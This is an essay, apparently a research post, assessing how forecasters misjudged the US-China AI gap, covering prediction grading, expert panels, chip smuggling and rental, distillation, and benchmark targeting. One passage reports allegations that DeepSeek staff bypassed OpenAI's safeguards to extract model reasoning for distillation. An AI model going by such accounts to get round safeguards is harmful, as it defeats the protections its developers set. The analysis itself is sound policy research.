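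State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists this prediction as a hit because Kimi K3 reached first place in Arena's front-end code ranking in July. The grading note adds that this was a lead on one task, "not overall or sustained model supremacy".

Before the grading, State of AI had published a stricter test. A model had to rank first on a widely followed leaderboard of broad ability and keep its lead through routine updates. The test specified that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." K3 fails that test because it had no outright lead on either the Artificial Analysis index or Arena's general text ranking. According to *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), Anthropic led the index and Google led the Arena ranking when the report appeared. The report called the frontier a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of them American.

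The firm's middle grade, "partial", would have suited this prediction better than a hit. It is for predictions that got the direction right but missed a specific condition. The prediction was about overtaking the frontier, and the two leaderboards it gave as examples are best known for their overall rankings, whereas K3's lead was in front-end code. In his launch essay, Benaich described the success as a Chinese lab topping "a major task leaderboard", but the word "task" was not in the prediction. There is still a case for the hit, because the original wording required only "a major leaderboard", Arena was one of the two examples, and K3's lead was clear.

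Polymarket's traders gave nearly the opposite answer to a similar question. In May 2026 they put the chance of a Chinese model reaching first place in Arena's overall ranking by 30 June at 2.5%. Their deadline was three months earlier than Benaich's, but the choice of ranking matters more. Because of these differences, Benaich can claim a hit and the traders can also claim a good Brier score.

### The rest of the list

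The only other full hit from the 2025 list also depends on a generous reading. The prediction was that a major AI lab would return to releasing frontier models openly to win over the American administration. As evidence, State of AI Report cites open models from Poolside and Nvidia, a promised one from the startup Reflection AI, and large labs' support for open-weight advocacy. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* had described a strong hit as a major frontier lab releasing or promising a model at or near the frontier and explicitly justifying it by American competitiveness. Reflection meets the political condition, since it presents itself as America's open frontier lab. But none of the three companies is in Benaich's three-lab race, and Meta did the opposite of what was predicted, closing its best model.

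If both hits became partials, the firm's score for its 2025 predictions would fall from 45% to 35%, counting each partial as half a hit.

An earlier prediction about open models did better. In October 2024 the firm predicted that an open alternative to OpenAI's o1 would beat it on a range of reasoning benchmarks within a year, and DeepSeek released R1 three months later. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 beat o1 by 79.8% to 79.2% on a mathematics competition, 97.3% to 96.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 49.2% to 48.9% on 500 software repairs. The last two leads were only four or five problems and one or two repairs. These results satisfy the prediction as worded, though o1 scored higher on other tests.

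Two older predictions show how much a prediction's score depends on its deadline and threshold. In 2021 the firm expected Anthropic to establish itself within a year as a "third pole" of research into general AI. It marked this as a miss in 2022, but four years later Anthropic was one of the three leaders. In 2018 it predicted a "significant research breakthrough" from a lab in China. It counted this as a hit after Chinese labs won a video-recognition contest and trained an image model in four minutes, a standard so low that the prediction was almost certain to succeed.

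State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses over nine editions. The report acknowledges that these predictions are self-graded, and it gives a reason for each verdict so that readers can dispute it. It argues that its record shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because most of its predictions were unlikely to come true. That is plausible, but it can't be checked because the predictions had no stated probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if each event had a 10% chance of happening, but poor if each had a 70% chance.

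Outsiders haven't always thought the predictions were bold. The education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in its review *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025) that the 2025 predictions "mostly seem like matters of course". Its first example, a prediction that AI agents would make over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, turned out to be wrong.

Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) drew 31 forecasters, whose median forecast was four. The firm behind the report judged five of its eight predictions true. The forecasters had to predict both what would happen in AI and how generous the graders would be.

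A second yearly list has the same problem, but worse. The investor Rob Toews predicted in Forbes that China's AI chip sector would make "significant strides" in 2026 that would eventually lead to Nvidia's decline. The Manifold market *China’s domestic AI chip sector will make significant strides* will settle on whatever grade Toews gives, even if the market's creator disagrees. Toews could defend either grade, because Huawei made nearly twice as many AI chips in 2026 as in 2025, but its share of the world's new computing power probably fell.

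None of the firm's nine predictions for 2027 is about the gap between countries. The closest is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model, which could quickly erase a lead if the thief was a rival developer.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids most of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make precise, falsifiable forecasts every month: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Participants explain their reasoning in writing. The institute plans to run the panel for three years,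 long enough to find out which members are accurate.

Very little of this work deals with who leads. The institute's highlights from waves 1 to 4, 8 and 9 contain no forecast of which country will be ahead, how many months Chinese models will trail or whether open models will catch up. One of the waves in between covered security and geopolitics, where such a question would fit, but the later summaries mention only its theme. The highlights therefore include no forecast to compare with the Metaculus forecast of an 11.6-month lag in training compute.

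LEAP does have forecasts of how fast the frontier will move, which is half of what a gap forecast needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. The test had only 15 problems, so the experts expected about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five. Even so, the 2026 forecast was less than half of GPT-5.2's score, and the 2030 forecast came true about five years early.

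The panel's forecasts were closer in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On 8 May, METR credited Anthropic's Mythos Preview with 3.1 hours, so most of the progress the panel expected for the year had happened before the survey closed.

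Experts who underestimate the leader haven't necessarily misjudged the gap, because the followers may also be moving faster than expected. To get a forecast of the gap, the institute could ask each question twice, once about the best American model and once about the best Chinese one. The difference between the two predicted dates for reaching a given score would be the forecast lag in months.

The panel's longer-range forecasts bear on claims that a lead could become permanent. Amodei's claim relied on AI smarter than almost all humans arriving in 2026 or 2027. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do, the experts' middle date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation,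 at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That differs from Amodei's description, but not enough to explain a difference of more than 20 years between the forecasts.

In another LEAP forecast, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but those were already public, so the order didn't count. If Washington did block a release, the measured gap between released models would shrink without any progress by the followers.

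### What a panel's answer means

Readers can misunderstand even a careful panel's numbers. As commenters noted under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first announcement because it had presented some answers as plain probabilities when they were forecasts of what panel members would say later. If a panellist expects 40% of colleagues to say in 2030 that China leads, that isn't a 40% chance that China will lead, and the panellist may be certain that it won't.

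Superforecasters' median date for AI to beat the human superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast, was 2028, against 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the superforecasters' earlier date did not reflect great faith in AI. Good Judgment has an interest in saying so because it sells human superforecasters' predictions, but it quotes one participant's sound objection to the question: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

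The same objection applies to the prediction about a major leaderboard. Suppose there are 20 rankings and a Chinese model has a 5% chance of leading each one. If the rankings were independent, the chance of leading at least one would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Real rankings overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a forecast that accepts any ranking is still much easier to get right than one that names the ranking in advance.

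### Surveys of foreign policy specialists

The Council on Foreign Relations came closer to asking who will lead. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026, mostly from the council's own members. Respondents used a slider to predict how many actors could build frontier AI in 2035, from 0 (two or three) to 100 (dozens, independently). Forty-six per cent expected concentration and 54% expected frontier AI to spread. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60.

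The small majority depends on who answered. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64. The oldest group made up about two fifths of those who gave their age. If it had made up one fifth and the other two groups had split the rest evenly, 52% would have expected concentration. Knowledge of AI may matter too, as 39% called themselves familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments.

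A larger uncertainty comes from the wording, because an "actor" could be a country or a company. Two people who both expect 2035 to look like 2026 could therefore give very different answers. One might count Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and choose concentration, while the other might also count every developer within about six months of them, including several Chinese companies, and move the slider well towards the other end. Brandt and Segal suggest that different ideas of diffusion may partly explain the split.

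In its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR also asked what would follow if a major open-source release matched the frontier. More than 65% of respondents thought this would spread frontier capabilities. One month after the survey closed, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came close to the frontier but did not match it. A repeat of the survey could show whether K3 changed respondents' minds.

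Broader surveys are easy to mistake for forecasts about AI, but a country could have the larger economy and still trail in AI. Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) surveyed strategists and foresight experts in autumn 2025 about the coming decade. Most of the roughly 450 respondents, from 72 countries, expected that by 2036 the United States would no longer be the dominant power and China would have overtaken it economically, according to Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026).

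Yearly surveys of AI forecasters have clearer rules, but their questions tend to be about the best score from any country. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares one such survey with the results. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, the best score started at 72%. The median forecast was 88%, and the best model reached 81%. The forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, the hacking test.

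| Date | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Air Street Capital: a Chinese lab makes a significant breakthrough within a year | Contest win and a fast training run | Cannot be scored, as it set no threshold |
| 2021 | Air Street Capital: Anthropic becomes a third pole of research within a year | Not by 2022, but one of three leaders in 2026 | Wrong |
| October 2024 | Air Street Capital: an open model beats o1 on a range of reasoning tests | R1 did so narrowly in January 2025 | Right |
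| October 2025 | Air Street Capital: a Chinese lab overtakes the frontier on a major leaderboard | K3 led in front-end code but not overall | Right if a task ranking counts, otherwise wrong |
| October 2025 | Air Street Capital: a major lab returns to open frontier models to please Washington | Nvidia and smaller labs released or promised open models | Right in direction but wrong in size |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts: best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | At least 33% | Right in direction but wrong in size |
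| For 2026 | Toews: China's chip sector makes significant strides | More chips, but probably a smaller share of world computing power | Cannot be scored |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP experts: time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Not yet due |
| Spring 2026 | CFR respondents: 54% expect frontier AI to spread to dozens of actors by 2035 | Deadline is 2035 | Not yet due |

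## Which assumptions failed

The forecasters who missed by the most usually exaggerated the American lead. They tended to assume that China couldn't get computing power without buying chips, that leading companies could keep their methods secret, and that a follower would have to spend as much as the leader had. People who announced that China had caught up erred by relying on public benchmarks and leaving out models that American companies had built but not released.

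### Chip bans and computing power

A ban on selling chips to China works only if Chinese developers can't get computing power some other way. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the other ways in detail. Around the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, or 14% of the world's total.

| Route | H100 equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
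| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need for training and for serving users, came to almost the same total.

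Many of the legal purchases date from before the rules tightened. Chinese companies bought about 200,000 of Nvidia's A100s before October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips, and sold about 240,000 of them before the United States banned those too a year later. DeepSeek trained V3, one of China's most impressive models, on H800s, which the first version of the controls had allowed.

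Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H200's computing speed but plenty of memory bandwidth, so it was better suited to running models for users than to training them. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted sales in April 2025. Permitted sales have mattered less since then. Washington agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, but Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November 2026.

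Smuggling grew as the rules tightened. Allen told Congress in 2025 that, according to industry sources, large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of the AI computing power in China.

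Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the allegations in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. It then multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the volume each might handle. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch thinks anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggling was detected, so the first method's total could vary eightfold.

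The allegations are also uncertain. Nearly two fifths of the alleged total comes from Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips. In late 2025 Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported, but it later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Trade records provide separate evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

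Rental is the largest route to banned chips and the hardest to measure. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent these chips legally if the chips were outside China and their owner wasn't Chinese. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes internal documents, seen by Reuters, that record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) reports that one order, from an Alibaba subsidiary, was for 440 Blackwell systems worth $1.52 billion. The documents don't show who used the systems, and Alibaba says its subsidiary never broke American rules.

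Officials knew little about how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency was still working this out in August 2026. Anyone who had forecast the effect of the export controls before then lacked one of the most important numbers, the amount of computing power these companies rented.

Even so, the leaks explain only part of the error. Without smuggled and rented chips, Chinese companies would have had slightly less than half the computing power they had. At the growth rates used earlier for the lag formula, that would have added a little over three months to their lag. Losing the legally purchased chips as well would have added about five months in total. A country six months behind would then have been nine to eleven months behind, whereas many forecasters expected two or three years.

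The effect on China's best models could be larger than this, because the smuggled and rented chips include many of the newest ones. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because the data centres are far away. A reader objected that distance is no real barrier to training, and that China's limits on sending user data abroad probably matter more. I find the objection convincing, because the chips in a training run need fast connections to one another but don't need a fast connection to China.

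The best defence of the controls is that they made chips scarcer and more expensive. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the original price. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that black-market prices for Nvidia's B300 systems reached $2.8 million in November 2026 as Nvidia limited rentals to Chinese customers. At double the price, a fixed budget buys half as many chips, which the formula equates to about three months of lag.

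A new American rule will test how much China depends on rented computing power. Data centres abroad now need a licence to rent a Chinese company more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s, and existing providers have until February 2027 to get one or stop, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). The article also cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips supply 24% of Chinese AI companies' computing power and smuggled chips 22%. The combined share of 46% is close to ChinaTalk's 52%.

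The assumption that denying chip sales denies compute was right in direction but wrong in size.

### How methods spread

Aschenbrenner expected American companies' secrets to be worth more than their chips. The history of reasoning models suggests that such secrets last only months. Epoch AI notes that several companies, including DeepSeek, followed OpenAI's o1 within months with reasoning models of their own. They didn't have OpenAI's method, but they knew the idea worked and could put their own researchers on it.

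Researchers changing employers probably explains less. Some move from leading companies to smaller ones, such as from OpenAI to France's Mistral, but others go the opposite way. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, but China still has many at home. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. A country with that many specialists can rediscover a good deal without hiring from companies like OpenAI.

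The failed forecasts depended on American companies' secrets lasting for years, and that assumption was wrong. The best argument for it is that these companies now publish fewer methods, conceal their models' reasoning and keep some models private, but these measures delay followers by months.

### Distillation and what it can explain

American companies say that Chinese developers have also learned directly from their models. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying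 from Claude. A White House memorandum from April 2026, quoted by CNAS (2026), described "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China.

DeepSeek has denied part of this. It told the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which may contain text written by other AI models. By late 2024 the web was full of ChatGPT's answers, so a model could learn to identify itself as ChatGPT without any campaign to copy it. DeepSeek's model often did this, and the habit is a popular piece of evidence against the company. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites it in calling distillation "clearly critical" to DeepSeek's success.

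Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, The Decoder reported. But Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's outputs could have shaped only the last few weeks of K3's training.

Under the lag formula, the threefold gain from distillation considered earlier would shorten the lag by roughly five months. A sixfold gain, the largest consistent with Epoch's evidence from Olmo 3, would shorten it by about eight. China's lag fell by roughly nine months between May 2024 and July 2026, so a threefold gain could account for more than half of the fall.

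Distillation doesn't explain the fall in the gap well, because most of it took place by September 2024. The best-known accusations concern DeepSeek's V3, R1 and later models, which were all released after that. American progress had also nearly stopped for a year after GPT-4, which gave every follower time to catch up. Distillation better explains how Chinese developers have kept up since.

Nobody can give a firm figure for how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress, mainly because companies don't publish their training data. The term "distillation" also covers very different practices, from copying millions of answers to asking a stronger model to grade a weaker one. scaling01 looked for a date when Chinese progress suddenly sped up, which might show when large-scale distillation began. Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis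 index since around August to October 2025. But scaling01 gives other possible explanations. Catching up may be easier than leading, developers may have aimed at the tests in that index, or the two fastest Chinese companies may have been lucky.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the committee on the CCP, found that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Brookings argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese developers have published real innovations. Both can be true, but the estimates above suggest that distillation contributed months of progress, not that Chinese companies would have nothing without it.

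### What a follower has to spend

DeepSeek estimated the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The run used 2,048 H800 chips for just under two months. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had about 24 times as many chips of that generation. The $5.6 million excludes any experiments DeepSeek ran on the others.

Before DeepSeek released V3, forecasters had assumed that a follower needed a budget like OpenAI's. Afterwards, some commentators concluded that $6 million was enough, but they were comparing the cost of one V3 training run with another company's whole research programme. CyberScoop and many others later attached the same figure to DeepSeek's R1 model.

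Compute is a better basis for comparison. DeepSeek's V3 took about a sixth as much as GPT-4, which was 21 months older. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 2.8 each year, as Fogelson and colleagues estimate, matching GPT-4 should take about a sixth of the compute after 21 months. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend, but a follower could have expected most of the saving just from starting later.

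Cheaper chips reduce a follower's costs further. Together, the two trends cut the cost of reaching a given capability about 3.8-fold a year. A follower seven months behind would pay 46% of what the leader paid, and one 14 months behind would pay 21%. Followers don't always achieve these savings. Only months before DeepSeek-V3, Meta used far more compute to train Llama 3.1 405B, a weaker model.

The assumption was wrong about catching up, but it could still hold for overtaking. A company that wants to pass the leader has nobody to copy and must pay for its own failed experiments. Epoch points out that copying methods and distilling models mainly help a follower catch up, and that only new inventions could put it ahead. No Chinese company has yet taken the lead on a broad index, so the assumption hasn't been tested on overtaking.

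### Aiming at public benchmarks

A developer who knows what is on a test can train a model on similar tasks, and the score will rise faster than the model's ability at other work. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, of which 24 tested vision or work as an agent. According to scaling01, none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, yet Opus 4.8 scores slightly higher on Epoch's index.

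Ihle and colleagues found open models about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones. That difference is the best estimate of the effect of aiming at benchmarks, though some of it arises because the two sets of tests cover different skills.

Distillation may make the problem worse, because a student model can learn a teacher's answers to familiar questions without its wider knowledge. OpenAI's small "mini" models, for example, are worse than the full ones at recalling facts, but people don't always notice. Epoch reports that voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The American lead on Arena in March 2026, which newspapers described as almost nothing, also implied winning about 56% of votes, so it was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's flagship and its cheap version.

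Some of K3's strength is real. It matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and this work saves researchers time and computing power. American companies also aim at benchmarks, so the practice distorts the measured gap only to the extent that one side does it more. Public scores correctly show who leads, but they understate the lead by several months.

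### Models that leaders hold back

Measurements of the gap normally use release dates, but a company may use a model for months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01's reading of its documentation. The company announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

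Leaving out Mythos Preview has little effect on the backward-looking gap. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's scale at 161, with a range of 158 to 166. If we count the model from the day Anthropic's staff got it, it passed Kimi K3's level about nine days before GPT-5.4 Pro, the first released model to do so. This raises the shorter estimate of K3's lag from 4.4 months to 4.7.

The forward-looking gap changes more, because counting from February instead of April adds six weeks to scaling01's projection of 11 months. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro to the public in late April, and it scored about the same on Epoch's index as Anthropic's model. Anthropic's hidden lead in general ability was therefore about two months.

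The restriction mattered more in hacking because it gave defenders time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that Zhipu's open model could also build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and nearly seven after its staff began using it. The House Homeland Security Committee cited this finding, which came from an American developer, as evidence that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The gap in the committee's example is still five to seven months, but a six-month-old capability has become more dangerous.

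GLM-5.3 is also evidence against the strongest claims about distillation. Zhipu could not openly buy access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's public models block many of the answers Zhipu would have needed. Zhipu may have copied related skills from other American models, but it probably had to do much of the work itself.

Unreleased models could distort the comparison in either direction. scaling01 suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished stronger models and were delaying their release because of legal uncertainty. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and the House committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the best ones. So far, release dates have been useful for measuring the backward-looking gap but less reliable for judging what the leaders can do.

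### The forecasters' own failings

Western forecasters often had an outdated picture of Chinese research. One commenter on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* said the forum had been sceptical because little AI research had come out of China until a few years earlier. Yet by 2022 Chinese researchers were a large presence at the main conferences.

Forecasters also didn't know which companies to watch. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Zhipu out of a university, and that a phone maker and a food-delivery company have also built strong models. The delivery company, Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Gul thinks this variety of origins is one reason even experienced China watchers are often surprised.

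Reading more Chinese sources would have helped, but probably not enough. DeepSeek wrote its technical reports in English, and most people still ignored the company until V3. Toner, Xiao and Ding talked to Chinese researchers in 2023 and still overstated the gap.

A second mistake was to treat the newest release as a trend, as Schmidt's changes of mind and the headlines about Kimi K3 show. Even careful extrapolation can't settle whether China will catch up. In the same article, scaling01 extended the trends on two indexes and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's.

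Many forecasters also had a stake in the policy debate. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China, while his company lobbied to sell more of them there. Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls, accused Chinese rivals of copying its models and published warnings about the dangers of the rivals' models. Both companies may believe what they say, and Anthropic's finding on GLM-5.3 agrees with CAISI's view that it was the most capable open model at hacking. But outsiders should look for a second source before relying on either company.

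A forecaster's stake in a policy doesn't always bias the forecast in a predictable direction. Someone who wants tighter controls can argue either that China is far behind, so the controls are working, or that it is close behind, so they need to be stricter. People may also keep quiet to help a policy they favor. One commenter on the forum guessed that opponents of an AI race had been slow to mention DeepSeek's progress because they didn't want to speed the race up.

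### The causes ranked by evidence

| Cause of error | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Methods spread within months | Dated releases and published papers on reasoning models | New secrets may last longer |
| 2. Followers pay less | V3 used a sixth of GPT-4's compute | Savings may not help a follower overtake |
| 3. Chips arrive by other routes | Sales records, indictments and trade data | Smuggling estimates vary more than fivefold |
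| 4. Public benchmarks flatter followers | Longer lags on private tests | Private tests also cover different skills |
| 5. Distillation | Accusations from several companies, and experiments on small models | Nobody outside the companies can see the training data |
| 6. Leaders hold models back | Mythos Preview | One well-documented case, with a small effect on the measured lag |
| 7. Forecasters' biases | Quotations and obvious interests | Hard to show that a bias caused a particular error |

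We ranked the causes by how sure we are that each one had an effect, not by how large the effect was. Distillation is fifth because the size of its effect is very uncertain, but it could have reduced the lag by more than smuggling and rental combined. The first two causes have the best evidence partly because developers publish papers and outsiders can estimate training compute, whereas smugglers don't publish what they do.

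Some assumptions held up. Forecasters who expected China to make few advanced chips were right about total computing power, even when they underestimated the number of chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The broader assumption that compute matters also held up. Chinese developers have stayed close behind with much less of it, but the companies with the most compute have kept the lead.

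## Forecasts not yet due and how far to trust them

Since July 2026, forecasters have disagreed about whether the gap between American and Chinese models will grow or shrink. Those who expect it to grow mostly base their forecasts on new American restrictions on chips and distillation, while those who expect it to shrink mostly extrapolate from past scores. Few of the forecasts give both a date and a measure. One that does, about when Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, could come true within weeks.

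When judging a forecast that is not yet due, it helps to ask whether it gives a date and a measure, whether it infers a lead from a resource such as chips, whether it relies on a single release, and how similar forecasts fared. Forecasts of computing power have mostly held up, but people who used them to predict a lead usually overestimated its length. Doubleword's is the only dated trend line that has come due, and it was wrong.

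### The November rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, and the rule took effect three days later. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), anyone sending American chips to a data centre abroad needs an export licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s provide.

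Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power (quoted in Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). The two estimates given earlier were 24% and 36%. Under the lag formula, losing all the overseas computing power would add 1.3 to 2.1 months to China's lag.

The loss would grow over time. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that the computing power available to Chinese firms abroad would rise from about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. But Beijing could make up part of the loss by approving chip imports. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that it has withheld approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would replace more than half of the computing power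 projected for the end of 2026.

The rule also leaves some routes open. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A forecast that depends on China losing all access may therefore never be properly tested.

### Moonshot's release schedule

Unnamed people told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would in that case arrive in mid-2027.

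Moonshot is more exposed than most companies to losing access to computing power abroad. In *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), Michael Parekh summarises a report by the technology news site The Information that the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centres abroad. As a hypothetical example, if Moonshot lost four fifths of all its computing power, the formula would add more than seven months to its lag.

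A longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model was as close to the frontier as the last. If every model is five months behind on the day it is released and the next comes six months later, the lag grows to 11 months and averages eight. If the next comes a year later, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11.

China's overall lag would grow by less, because other companies release models in between. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were best placed to cope because they had invested early in data centres in China. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was gloomier and told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

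The forecast is hard to score because nobody has defined a "major release", and Moonshot's releases don't match the "usual" six-month interval whether or not point versions count. Moonshot launched Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, a year apart. If K2.5 and K2.6 count too, the interval has recently been about three months.

K4 might also take longer because of its size. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reported in July that Moonshot planned to make it significantly larger than K3. If K4 arrives in July 2027, outsiders won't know how much of the wait the rule caused. A release in January wouldn't refute the forecast, because existing data centres can serve Chinese customers until mid-February. The best evidence against the forecast would be a spring release after Moonshot had lost its overseas chips.

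Moonshot may not lose them all. Hess (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that the company was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe in early November. KIberblick says the rule covers every country outside the United States, but Parekh mentions only Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. If Parekh's list is complete, the rule doesn't cover Europe.

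Zhipu offers an earlier test. The Business Times reported that the company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. It now hopes to release it by the end of the year, though the new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. One source partly blamed American companies' better safeguards against distillation, which would have contributed to the delay before the chip rule had much time to take effect.

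### "Up to nine months behind"

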